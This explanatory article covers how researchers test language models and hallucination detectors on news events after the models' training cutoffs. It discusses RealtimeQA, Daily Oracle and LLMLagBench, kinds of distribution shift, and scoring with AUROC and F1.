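# Testing language models and hallucination detectors on events after their training data

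## Knowledge cutoffs, distribution shift and detectors

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Its developers gather that text up to some date, called the knowledge cutoff. Researchers can test the model on material it cannot have learned by asking it about later events. They can similarly test a hallucination detector, a second program that estimates whether a model's answer is false, by training it on answers to questions about earlier news and testing it on answers to questions about later news. Question sets such as RealtimeQA, which regularly releases questions about current events, include the dates needed to separate earlier questions from later ones.

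If a model's training text ends in 2023 and it is asked who won a film festival's directing prize in January 2024, it may still name the right person, by luck or because the previous year's reviews pointed to an obvious favourite. It may refuse, which here means answering that it does not know. Or it may hallucinate, which means producing a fluent answer that is false or unsupported by the evidence. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) reports a real example. OLMoE, a small open model, was asked who had been named Director of the Year at the January 2024 Palm Springs International Film Festival Awards. It named Alfonso Cuarón and listed his films, but the prize had gone to Greta Gerwig, the director of *Barbie*.

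Lucky answers are uncommon but not negligible. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) put 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 to several dozen models. One of them, an adapted version of a Mistral model, was asked 252 questions about events after its training data. It earned full marks on 20 (7.9%), partial marks on 10.7% and no marks on the rest. Some of those 20 were probably mistakes by the automatic grader, and some were guesses on questions such as which of two players won a tennis semi-final. The original Mistral model refused nearly every question about 2025 and got all 15 that it attempted wrong.

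Two models can lack the same facts and still differ greatly in how often they hallucinate. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a database of facts, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave answers that matched the reference descriptions 38.80% of the time. But Llama hallucinated in 30.00% of its answers and Gemma in 58.67%, because Llama refused more often. Refusals can also contain false claims. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that do not exist and found invented or incorrect claims in 17.2% of the 64 refusals it examined. Anyone who labels answers for a detector has to decide how to treat such refusals.

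### Where a model's knowledge ends

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or no information about the world. Developers often publish this date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for the company's flagship model, gives April 30, 2026. Anthropic gives two dates for each model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's *Models overview* lists July 2025 as the end of the training data and January 2025 as the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. The gap may exist because people keep writing about an event for months, so data collected soon after an event includes less about it. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, however, gives May 2026 for both dates.

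Stated cutoff dates can also be far from accurate. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is low when a model gives a text high probability, so the month with the lowest perplexity is the one whose versions the model has learned best. They call this month the effective cutoff. For models trained on a dataset called the Pile, it was March 2020, the same month as the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. For RedPajamas, whose training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, it was in 2019. Cheng and colleagues traced such gaps to the large amount of old text in new web crawls and to deduplication software that misses near-identical older versions.

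Pęzik and colleagues instead looked for sudden drops in answer quality as questions move forward in time. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, has a stated cutoff of July 2024, but its scores drop in September 2023, and the model gives September 2021 as its cutoff when asked directly. Claude Sonnet 4 shows two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, perhaps because its developers trained it in stages. A model's knowledge thus tends to taper off rather than stop at a single date, and a researcher who sorts questions by the stated cutoff may classify many events as "before" it even though the model learned almost nothing about them.

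### Which questions age

A post-cutoff question is one whose answer depends on an event after the knowledge cutoff of the model answering it, so the same question can be post-cutoff for one model but not for another. The cutoff necessarily matters only for questions that require knowledge of the world. If the prompt includes a passage that contains the answer, the model only needs to read it, and a passage from 2026 is not obviously harder to read than one from 2019. The cutoff also doesn't matter for questions that reasoning alone can settle, such as sums.

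Questions drawn from recent news can still be about events before a model's training cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues had a language model extract 8,415 candidate questions from news reports and kept 1,713 after checking them by hand. The rejected questions included one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 and one, from an April 2022 report, about the winner of the 2021 Grand National.

A single question can also require both knowledge from training and reading of a supplied passage. The passage that Fonseca and colleagues supplied for the Palm Springs question mentions only "the 'Barbie' director", so the model still has to provide the name. Given the passage, OLMoE incorrectly named Liesl Tommy, while Gemma 4, a larger model from Google, correctly answered "Greta Gerwig". The language model used as a judge marked both answers as hallucinated, the second presumably because the name does not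 appear in the passage. The same label is often used for false answers and for answers that the passage does not support, although these are different errors.

### Three ways for the data to shift

Call the model that answers the questions the host model. A detector takes in some description of an answer, x, which may be the text itself or numbers read from inside the host model. The label y is 1 if the answer is hallucinated and 0 if it is not. The training data follow some joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the frequency of each combination. Distribution shift, as *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it, is any change in that joint distribution between the old data and the new. One can write the distribution in two ways, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses to sort the kinds of shift:

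p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. With news questions, an election may dominate one year and a football tournament the next, so the answers contain different names and numbers. The link between a given signal and falsehood can stay the same, but a detector may still become less accurate because it learned that link only approximately, and mostly from answers about elections.

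In label shift, p(y) changes, but hallucinated answers look the same as before, and so do correct ones. Here p(y = 1) is the base rate, the share of answers that are hallucinated. Suppose that a sign of hesitation appears in 60% of hallucinated answers and 20% of correct ones. If the base rate is 50% on questions from before the cutoff, an answer with the sign has a 0.75 probability of being hallucinated, and an answer without it has a 0.33 probability. If the base rate rises to 90% on questions from after the cutoff, and the sign remains as common in each kind of answer, these probabilities become 0.96 and 0.82, so even an answer without the sign is probably hallucinated.

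That example also shows that the categories overlap, because the change in the base rate altered p(y | x) too. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) tabulates which quantities change under each kind of shift. When the base rate shifts, all of them change except p(x | y).

Concept shift usually refers to cases where the relation between x and y itself changes. Suppose a model with a 2023 cutoff is asked who the British prime minister is, without being given the date. It answers "Rishi Sunak", with the same internal signals every time. That answer was correct in June 2024 but false in August 2024. Because x is the same in both months, a detector that uses only x must return the same score both times, so one of its two verdicts must be wrong.

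If the correct answers change but the inputs don't, the change cannot be detected without new labels. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) shows this with models for tabular data by permuting the labels of a test set without changing the inputs. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, yet on nine of ten datasets the score of a monitor designed to detect shifts stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. On the tenth, the sampling procedure had slightly altered the inputs, and the monitor responded to that. Somebody therefore has to check the answers to later questions against what happened, because comparing those questions with the old ones will not reveal this kind of change.

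A temporal out-of-distribution test, which uses data from a later period than the training data, can contain all of these shifts at once. The date of the test data does not indicate how much of each shift is present.

### What detectors take in and give out

Fonseca and colleagues sort existing detectors into three families.

Sampling-based detectors ask the host model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and measure how far the answers agree. In a simple version of one such method, semantic uncertainty, a program groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ q log q, where q is the share of answers in each group. Five answers that name the same prizewinner give an entropy of 0. Five different names give log 5, about 1.61, and a split of three, one and one gives about 0.95. If the host model repeats the same false answer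 five times, the entropy is also 0, so the detector misses the error. On OLMoE, Fonseca and colleagues measured 6.7 seconds per 100 tokens (pieces of words) for this method, compared with 1.1 seconds for generating an answer once.

Internal-signal detectors need only one generated answer. As the host model produces each token, it computes a probability for every candidate, and a flat distribution where a name should appear suggests that the model has little basis for choosing one. Perplexity is a score computed from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Other scores summarise the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next, or the attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on earlier ones. These scores use fixed formulas and require no labelled answers.

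Trained detectors learn from labelled examples. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier on the host model's internal activations. *PARALLAX* (2026) describes a typical one: run the question and answer through the model, take the hidden states at the answer's tokens from a layer between 60% and 85% of the way up, average them into a single vector h, and fit a logistic classifier, which returns a score between 0 and 1:

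s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The weights w and the constant b come from the labelled examples. The hidden states can come from a different model than the one that wrote the answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026), for example, reads them from a separate observer model that processes the finished text. InnerExpert also belongs to this family, but it uses summary scores instead of the raw hidden states. Fonseca and colleagues trained it on news questions from 2024 and 2025 and tested it on questions from 2026.

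Temporal tests are most challenging for trained detectors, because their weights reflect whatever separated hallucinated from correct answers in the training period, including coincidental patterns specific to that period. Detectors that use a fixed formula have no such weights and are less affected, but they are not immune. Every detector outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an answer counts as hallucinated, usually using old data.

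### Scoring a detector

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one, with ties counting half. Suppose a detector gives two hallucinated answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all three correct answers' scores and the 0.4 is higher than two of them, so the hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance level, and anything below 0.5 means the detector tends to score correct answers above hallucinated ones.

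F1 starts from verdicts. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated, recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the answers scored 0.9 and 0.6. Precision, recall and F1 are all one half. If correct answers became ten times as common, with the same scores, there would be two hallucinated answers and thirty correct ones.

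| | 2 hallucinated, 3 correct | 2 hallucinated, 30 correct |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| F1, threshold 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| F1, threshold 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| F1, threshold 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The AUROC does not change, because there are ten times as many pairs and the detector ranks ten times as many of them correctly. F1 at a threshold of 0.5 falls from 0.50 to 0.15, because there are now ten false alarms for the one hit. The best of the three thresholds also changes, from 0.35 to 0.7. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold. If every score on later questions were halved, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but a detector with its threshold left at 0.5 would flag nothing.

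Real detectors show the same pattern. The probe in *Grounding Probes* reaches an F1 of 0.763 overall at a threshold of 0.5, but only about 0.40 on two models that hallucinate in roughly 10% of their answers. The version of InnerExpert that uses XGBoost, a decision-tree method, averages an AUROC of 0.912 but an F1 of only 0.553 on Gemma's answers across five datasets. It ranks the answers well, but the threshold chosen on the training data does not suit most of the new datasets.

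A high base rate of hallucination inflates F1, because flagging every answer gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate. Fonseca and colleagues tested OLMoE on a sample of NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 381 of its 400 answers were hallucinated. A detector that flagged every answer would therefore score an F1 of 0.976. Perplexity scored 0.972 on the same sample, even though its AUROC of 0.051 means it ranked the answers in almost exactly the wrong order.

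AUROC is unaffected by a change in the base rate only if the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, which is true of pure label shift but of few other shifts. It is also unreliable when one class is very small. OLMoE answered 2,318 of the training questions without a supporting passage, and the judge marked all but six of those answers as hallucinated. An AUROC for that condition alone would depend on where the detector ranked those six answers.

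## How weekly news questions divide data by time

RealtimeQA began as a weekly contest for question-answering systems. In *REALTIME QA*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) wanted to measure how well such systems answer questions about the present, such as how many home runs the baseball player Shohei Ohtani has hit this season. The right answer may be 24 one day and 25 the next. They did not have hallucination detectors in mind, but each question has a release date, so a researcher can split the set at any week.

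### How the questions are made

The questions come from the weekly news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week, a British magazine. Each site posts about ten questions, which makes about 30 a week and 120 a month. Kasai and colleagues left out the quizzes of the New York Times and ABC Australia because of a paywall and problems with automatic extraction. They ran the extraction script and posted the new set at 3 am GMT every Saturday. Teams could submit answers until the next set appeared. A team could also test a system on an old set, as long as the system used only data from before that week's deadline.

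When a set came out, a program sent each question to Google's search service and saved up to ten articles from the same three sites, with their publication dates. A system could read these articles before answering, but they did not always contain the answer. Kasai and colleagues manually checked their best system's answers for the first six weeks. They judged 52% of the answers correct, 34% wrong because of the search, and 13% wrong because the model misread what the search had found.

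The questions come in three forms. In the original form, the model picks one of the quiz's options. In a harder variant, "none of the above" replaces one option at random, so the model cannot just choose the least implausible answer. In the open-ended form, the model writes its own answer without seeing any options. Kasai and colleagues scored these answers by exact match and by word-level F1. In June 2022, for example, one question asked which national park had evacuated visitors because of floods. The correct answer was "Yellowstone National Park", but GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, answered "Yosemite National Park". This scores 0 on exact match, but the two answers share two of their three words, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67.

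Work on hallucination detectors mostly needs open-ended questions, because a detector that scores individual words can do little with a single-letter answer. Fonseca and colleagues therefore had their host models write answers of up to 65 tokens.

### The original results

Kasai and colleagues ran six systems on the 1,470 questions from 17 June 2022 to 2 June 2023. Four read retrieved text, either from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia or from the Google search. The other two answered from what they had learned in training. All the models are long out of date, so the results (in per cent) are mainly of historical interest.

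| Model | Retrieved text | Multiple choice | With "none of the above" | Open-ended, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-based model | Wikipedia, 2018 | 27.4 | 24.8 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | Wikipedia, 2018 | 43.9 | 35.8 | 13.3 |
| BART-based model | Google search | 46.9 | 37.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-3 | Google search | 66.5 | 58.4 | 34.6 |
| T5 | none | 39.1 | 35.3 | 9.7 |
| GPT-3 | none | 44.9 | 34.1 | 15.3 |

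Giving GPT-3 recent articles raised its multiple-choice accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, while the old Wikipedia text slightly lowered it. The questions are easy to answer with a search engine, and Kasai and colleagues answered 96.7% of a sample of 300 correctly.

The answer options also help the model a lot. Without any retrieved text, GPT-3 chose the right option out of four 44.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, but it gave the exact answer only 15.3% of the time when it had to write its own. Part of that gap arises because exact match is a strict measure. Even so, a model's multiple-choice accuracy on recent news does little to predict how often its free answers will be false.

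Many of the questions use phrases such as "this week", whose meaning depends on the date, so Kasai and colleagues put the date in the prompt. In the first six weeks, this lowered GPT-3's multiple-choice accuracy without retrieval from 45.8% to 39.7%. They suggest that accuracy fell because such recent dates were rare in the model's training data. The difference is only about eleven questions out of roughly 180, so it could be due to chance.

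GPT-3's accuracy with Google results also depended on when the search was run. It held steady or improved for about 24 hours after a question set came out, then fell substantially. Anyone who reruns the search years later for a question about "this week" may therefore retrieve articles about the wrong week.

### Which years the collection covers

Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues say in *REALTIME QA Datasheet* that live collection began on 17 June 2022. They also released 2,886 earlier questions, dating back to 3 January 2020, that other researchers could use to develop their systems.

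RealtimeQA's public releases seem to have stopped in January 2024. For *RetrievalQA*, Zhang, Fang and Chen (2024) took 397 questions dated 1 October 2023 to 12 January 2024, or about 27 a week, which is close to the original rate. Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also give 12 January 2024 as the last date in *NEOQA*. They needed later questions to test a newer model, so they used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to collect another 660 from the same quizzes, dated 18 January to 13 September 2024. The notes to *relive-qa*, a small project to write new questions in the same style, list the RealtimeQA repository as "ended Jan 2024?".

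Fonseca and colleagues, however, used RealtimeQA questions from 2024 to mid-2026, and they describe the platform as still releasing questions regularly. Either the releases resumed, or someone collected the later questions from the quizzes in another way, as Glockner and colleagues did for 2024.

The number of questions per week also fell. The 2,318 training questions that OLMoE answered without a passage average about 22 a week over 2024 and 2025, while the 365 test questions from January to June 2026 average about 14. A source may have dropped out, or a filter may have removed more questions. If one of the quizzes dropped out, the test questions would differ from the training questions in style and subject as well as date.

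### Three dates and their possible orders

When one model judges another, "after training" can mean after either model's training data. Fonseca and colleagues write that their 2026 questions test whether the detector generalises to "post-training events", which most naturally means events after the detector's training data. Elsewhere they say that wrong answers to "post-training questions" are mostly fabrications. That makes sense only if the questions are about events after the host model's training data, because the host writes the answers.

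Three dates are needed to keep these meanings apart:

- C is the host model's knowledge cutoff.
- T is the date of the last question in the detector's training set.
- E is the date of the event that a test question asks about.

A question is post-cutoff for the host if E is later than C. The test is a temporal one for the detector if E is later than T. The three dates can fall in six orders:

| Earliest to latest | Could the host have learned about events around T? | Could the host have learned about the tested event? | Is the event later than the detector's training data? |
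|---|---|---|---|
| C, T, E | no | no | yes |
| T, C, E | yes | no | yes |
| T, E, C | yes | yes | yes |
| C, E, T | no | no | no |
| E, C, T | no | yes | no |
| E, T, C | yes | yes | no |

Suppose a detector's training questions run from January 2024 to December 2025, and a test question asks about an event in March 2026. The event is new to the detector whichever host model it judges. Whether the event is also new to the host depends on the host's training cutoff.

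If the host's cutoff is in mid-2023 (C, T, E), its training data predates both the events in the training questions and the one in the test, so it guesses or refuses in both cases. Only the names and topics are new to the detector. A good result would show that the detector can handle new subject matter, but not that it still works when a host moves from events covered by its training data to events that are not.

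The same is true if the host's cutoff is May 2026 (T, E, C), the date Anthropic gives for Claude Opus 5, but for the opposite reason. That host could have read about all the events, including the one in March 2026.

The host's situation differs between the two sets of questions only if its cutoff falls between them, say at the end of January 2026 (T, C, E). The detector then learns from answers about events that the host's training data could cover, and is tested on answers about later events. The base rate of hallucination will probably rise sharply, and the signals inside the host may change as well. This is the hardest of the three tests, and probably the one most people imagine when they hear that a detector works on events "after the cutoff".

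The host's cutoff often falls partway through the period covered by the detector's training questions. If the cutoff were the end of June 2024 and the questions were spread evenly, three quarters of them would come from after it. The detector would then have trained on 18 months of answers about events missing from the host's training data, and the questions from 2026 would test it on more answers of the same kind.

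The three orders in which E comes before T do not provide a temporal test of the detector, even if the host knows nothing about the event. For example, if a researcher randomly splits questions from 2024 to 2026, every question may be post-cutoff for a host from 2023 (C, E, T), but the detector has trained on questions from the same weeks as the test questions.

All of this applies to answers that the host gives without evidence. With evidence, the main change is in the subject matter.

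### New events, changed facts and old facts

The date on a RealtimeQA question is its publication date. The event is usually less than a week older, so the two dates are usually nearly interchangeable, but this depends on what the question asks about.

Many questions are about a new event, like the one about the Yellowstone floods. A model whose training data ended before June 2022 has no earlier answer to repeat, and "Yosemite" is an unsurprising guess because it is another famous American national park.

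Other questions have answers that have changed, such as how many home runs Ohtani has hit or who the British prime minister is. The outdated answer may appear thousands of times in the model's training data, and the model may repeat it without expressing uncertainty. For these questions, E is the date the answer changed.

The rest are newly written questions about old facts. When Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in June 2022, one quiz question was what year the browser had first appeared. A model with a much earlier cutoff could answer it, because the answer had been the same for decades. Kasai and colleagues kept such questions because people do ask them when they read the news. Based on the first four weeks, they put the share of questions that do not strictly need recent information at about 10% in one place and about 12% in another.

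That estimate comes from a small sample, but if the share were the same in 2026, around 40 of the 365 test questions in Fonseca and colleagues' set would not depend on anything that happened that year. If a host gets nearly every question about new events wrong, most of its correct answers may be to the questions about old facts. A detector could then score well by distinguishing the two kinds of question, without detecting errors as such.

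A question can also move from one group to another. On 17 June 2022, RealtimeQA included a question about the hottest temperature ever recorded in the UK. Kasai and colleagues give it as an example of a question that is not time-sensitive. A month later the temperature in Britain passed 40°C for the first time and the answer changed, so anyone who reuses the question has to check the answer again.

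One way to remove old facts is to drop every question that a model can answer from memory. Zhang and colleagues put their questions to GPT-4 without any retrieved text and kept only those where its answer shared no word with the correct one. This simple filter removes too many questions. "Yosemite National Park" shares two words with "Yellowstone National Park", so the filter would have discarded the Yellowstone question as one that the model could answer. It would also discard lucky guesses, leaving a set on which GPT-4 is almost always wrong or refuses to answer.

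### Other datasets with dates

FreshQA is mainly useful for testing models on changed facts. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) describes it as a fixed set of 600 human-written questions whose answers can change over time. Its maintainers update it weekly. Because a question's wording can stay the same while its correct answer changes, it is easier to separate the effect of a changed fact from the effect of new names and topics. Not all of the answers change quickly, and Zhang and colleagues used only the 127 questions in the "fast-changing" group.

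DeepMind's *StreamingQA* is much larger, with 36,378 evaluation questions based on news articles, some written by people and others generated by a program. But Dai and colleagues list its last update as 2021, so current models could have read about all of its events during training. A researcher can still train a detector on the earlier questions and test it on the later ones, but none of the questions will be about events after a current model's training cutoff.

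Dai and colleagues built Daily Oracle, a dataset made up entirely of questions about new events. Each day a program selects six news articles, three at random and three on prominent topics. A language model summarises what is new in each article, then writes two true-or-false and two multiple-choice questions about it, phrased as predictions. One example is where the second known human case of bird flu in the US will be reported by March 2024. Dai and colleagues treat the article's publication date as the date of the event, and sort the questions by whether that date falls before or after each model's cutoff. The version they analysed has 29,988 questions, from January 2020 to September 2024.

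Most questions in the prediction format name a month instead of using phrases like "this week". A language model also scores each question from 0 to 2 on seven criteria, including whether it was impossible to answer before the article came out. The program keeps questions that score at least 13 out of 14. Questions about old facts can still pass this filter. One example from Dai and colleagues asks how many US states the total solar eclipse of 8 April 2024 will cross, "as reported by February 2024". Astronomers had calculated the eclipse's path years before, so a model with a much earlier cutoff could have learned the answer.

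## How models answer questions about events after their training data

A model's accuracy on news questions usually falls as the events become more recent, but rarely in a single step at the stated cutoff. Glockner and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model with a reported cutoff of December 2023, on RealtimeQA's multiple-choice questions from June 2022 to September 2024. They supplied no articles, to test whether the model could answer from memory. It did better on the older questions, and its accuracy dropped sharply around March 2023, nine months before the reported cutoff. They suggest that the effective cutoff for some sources is earlier than the reported one, as Cheng and colleagues had found. On news it had not seen, the model still beat the 25% expected from random choice among four options.

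With only one model, a drop in accuracy in spring 2023 could also mean that the quizzes became harder. Testing several models with different cutoffs on the same questions helps separate the two explanations, because harder questions should lower every model's accuracy at the same time. Dai and colleagues tested eight models on the Daily Oracle questions, again without articles. Between January 2020 and September 2024, average accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points on true-or-false questions, from 64.68% to 51.65%, and by about 14 points on multiple-choice questions, from 58.30% to 44.74%. They describe these as declines of 20% and 23%, which are relative to the starting accuracy.

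The table gives yearly multiple-choice accuracy, in per cent, for the five models with known cutoffs.

| Model | Cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 66.8 | 56.4 | 51.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 44.4 | 41.4 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 50.7 | 47.9 | 46.0 |
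| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | 47.9 | 50.7 | 46.8 | 45.2 | 43.7 |

The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 all drop most around their training cutoffs. GPT-4's score, for example, fell about ten points between 2022 and 2023. The two small models don't show this pattern, perhaps because they had learned less about the earlier news, so their scores had less room to fall.

All five models also did worse in 2022 than in 2021, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data runs to 2024. Dai and colleagues noticed that every model they tested began losing accuracy faster around September 2021. They suggest this is because popular training datasets contain more text from before that date, and because many websites blocked web crawlers after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Given ChatGPT's release date, the second explanation probably fits the later part of the decline better.

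They also compared each model's average yearly decline before and after its cutoff. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by 4.23% a year before the cutoff and 18.47% a year after it, but its decline on true-or-false questions slowed from 5.83% to 1.96% a year. The decline was steeper after the cutoff in six of the ten combinations of five models and two question forms. Some of these figures are based on very little data, since the questions end only about two months after Gemma's cutoff.

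Refusals account for part of the decline. Dai and colleagues told the models to give a definite answer and counted any refusal as wrong. The accuracy of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral, fell from 57.8% on true-or-false questions about events in 2020 to 36.3% on those about 2024, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They attribute this to more refusals, so Mixtral did not necessarily make more false claims about 2024.

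Giving models the article each question was based on raised most models' accuracy to around 90%, although most of them were still somewhat less accurate on later questions. Dai and colleagues think outdated knowledge interferes with how models read the articles, but newer articles may also be harder in other ways. Older articles helped less, and when the search could only return news from before Llama 3 8B's cutoff, the model sometimes did worse than with no articles.

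### Finding a cutoff from a model's answers

LLMLagBench, by Pęzik and colleagues, uses a model's answers to estimate where its training data ends. It has about seven questions for each week, all about facts that nobody could have known before the news reports, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. A second language model, DeepSeek-V3, scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 by comparing it with the correct one. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

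They then put the marks in order of date and search for changepoints, the dates at which the average mark shifts. The method, called PELT, divides the series into segments so as to minimise a total cost. In a simple version, the cost is

Σ (mark − average mark of its segment)² + β · (number of changepoints)

where β is a penalty for each changepoint.

Suppose a model's marks on eight successive questions are 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1 and 0. With no changepoint, the average is 1 and the squared differences from it add up to 6. With a changepoint after the fourth question, the segment averages are 1.75 and 0.25, and the squared differences add up to 1.5. If the penalty β is 2, the total including the penalty falls from 6 to 3.5, so the method places a changepoint there. A second changepoint would add another 2 to the total and could reduce the squared differences by at most 1.5, so the method stops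 at one. The number of changepoints therefore depends partly on β. With a small β, the method would treat minor fluctuations as cutoffs, and with a large one it would miss real changes.

The table compares the measured dates with the developers' stated dates and with what each model replied when asked for its cutoff. The last column gives the share of questions that each model refused after its last changepoint. All the models date from 2024 or 2025.

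| Model | Developer's date | Model's reply | Measured changepoints | Refusals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | December 2023 | March 2023 | 81% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
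| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

A changepoint can fall before the end of a model's training data, because developers may train the model to refuse questions about events after a certain date even though it has read later text. Those refusals lower its marks. The marks of xAI's Grok-4 dropped around the end of 2024, when its refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77%. This changepoint matched xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024, so the refusals probably began where the model's knowledge ended. Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method avoids this problem but requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold.

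Of the 35 models, 22 show more than one changepoint. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 marks on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its developers trained it in stages. If so, adding a smaller amount of newer material later would have left it with only patchy knowledge of the middle period.

Eleven models from nine developers have their first changepoint on either 19 or 26 February 2023. These changepoints may mark the end of each model's first stage of training, but nine developers are unlikely to have ended that stage in the same fortnight. Harder benchmark questions probably don't explain the drop either, because Grok-4 kept an average of about 1.7 marks from 2021 to late 2024, and GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on RealtimeQA, an unrelated set of questions, also dropped around March 2023. More likely,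 many developers relied on the same web data, which covered events after early 2023 less well.

### Refusals and wrong answers

Pęzik and colleagues told every model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. After its last changepoint, GPT-4o did so almost every time. Gemma 3 4B refused only 13% of questions, and its average mark was 0.14. Since a successful answer earned at least one mark, at most 14% of its answers could have earned any, so at least 73% of the questions received an answer that earned none.

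Pęzik and colleagues conclude that small models are more likely to hallucinate about recent events. The two Gemma models fit that pattern, but other models do not. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B refused 81% and 92% of questions about later events, while GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times their size, refused 32%. How developers train a model to respond when it doesn't know the answer seems to matter at least as much as the model's size.

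The prompt also affects how often models refuse, which makes refusal rates hard to compare between experiments. Dai and colleagues discouraged refusals, while Pęzik and colleagues invited them. A detector's training data will contain many more false answers if the host model's prompt discourages refusals.

### Reasoning models on news from 2023 and 2025

Researchers have used RealtimeQA to study this behaviour since at least 2023, when Wang and colleagues included its multiple-choice form in *DecodingTrust*, a set of trustworthiness tests for OpenAI's GPT models. In that form, a model can pick an option whether or not it knows the answer. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) used open-ended questions instead, to test whether a model becomes less willing to admit ignorance after its developers train it to reason by writing out intermediate steps before the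 answer.

They compared five ordinary instruction-tuned models, trained to follow requests, with ten reasoning models that developers had made in one of three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate written examples of reasoning. Three models came from this method.
- GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for good reasoning, for instance when it reaches the correct answer. Three models came from this method.
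- Distillation trains a smaller model on the output of a stronger reasoning model. The four distilled models learned from DeepSeek-R1.

Kini and colleagues tested 15 open models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. They used RealtimeQA questions from 2023, which they treated as covered by every model's training data, and from 6 August 2025 to the end of that year, which was after every model's cutoff. They gave the date in the prompt, asked for only the exact answer, and scored the answers by exact match.

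| Training | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2025 | Refusals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 6.31% | 5.22% | 24.52% |
| GRPO | 6.39% | 3.77% | 16.66% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | near zero | near zero | 77.39% |

The distilled models refused 8.15% of the 2025 questions, the lowest rate of all the models. The instruction-tuned models gave answers that did not match the reference on roughly 70% of the 2025 questions, and the GRPO models did so on roughly 80%. Some of those answers were probably right but worded differently.

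Models trained by supervised fine-tuning refused most often, but their refusal rate barely changed with the date of the question. They refused 73.55% of the 2023 questions, about four percentage points less than for the 2025 questions. A model that refused mainly when it lacked the knowledge to answer would answer far more of the older questions.

Some of these refusals may also be failures to produce an answer in the expected form. In a separate test on short moral questions, Kini and colleagues recorded a refusal rate for the smallest of these models, s1.1-1.5B, that fell from 100% to zero when they added five worked examples to the prompt. Five examples would probably not remove caution about moral questions. However, the larger models in the group kept refusing most of the time.

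To measure how far the training had changed each model, Kini and colleagues calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reasoning model P and the original model Q. For a given prompt x, it is

D(P‖Q) = average of log [P(y | x) / Q(y | x)] over responses y written by P

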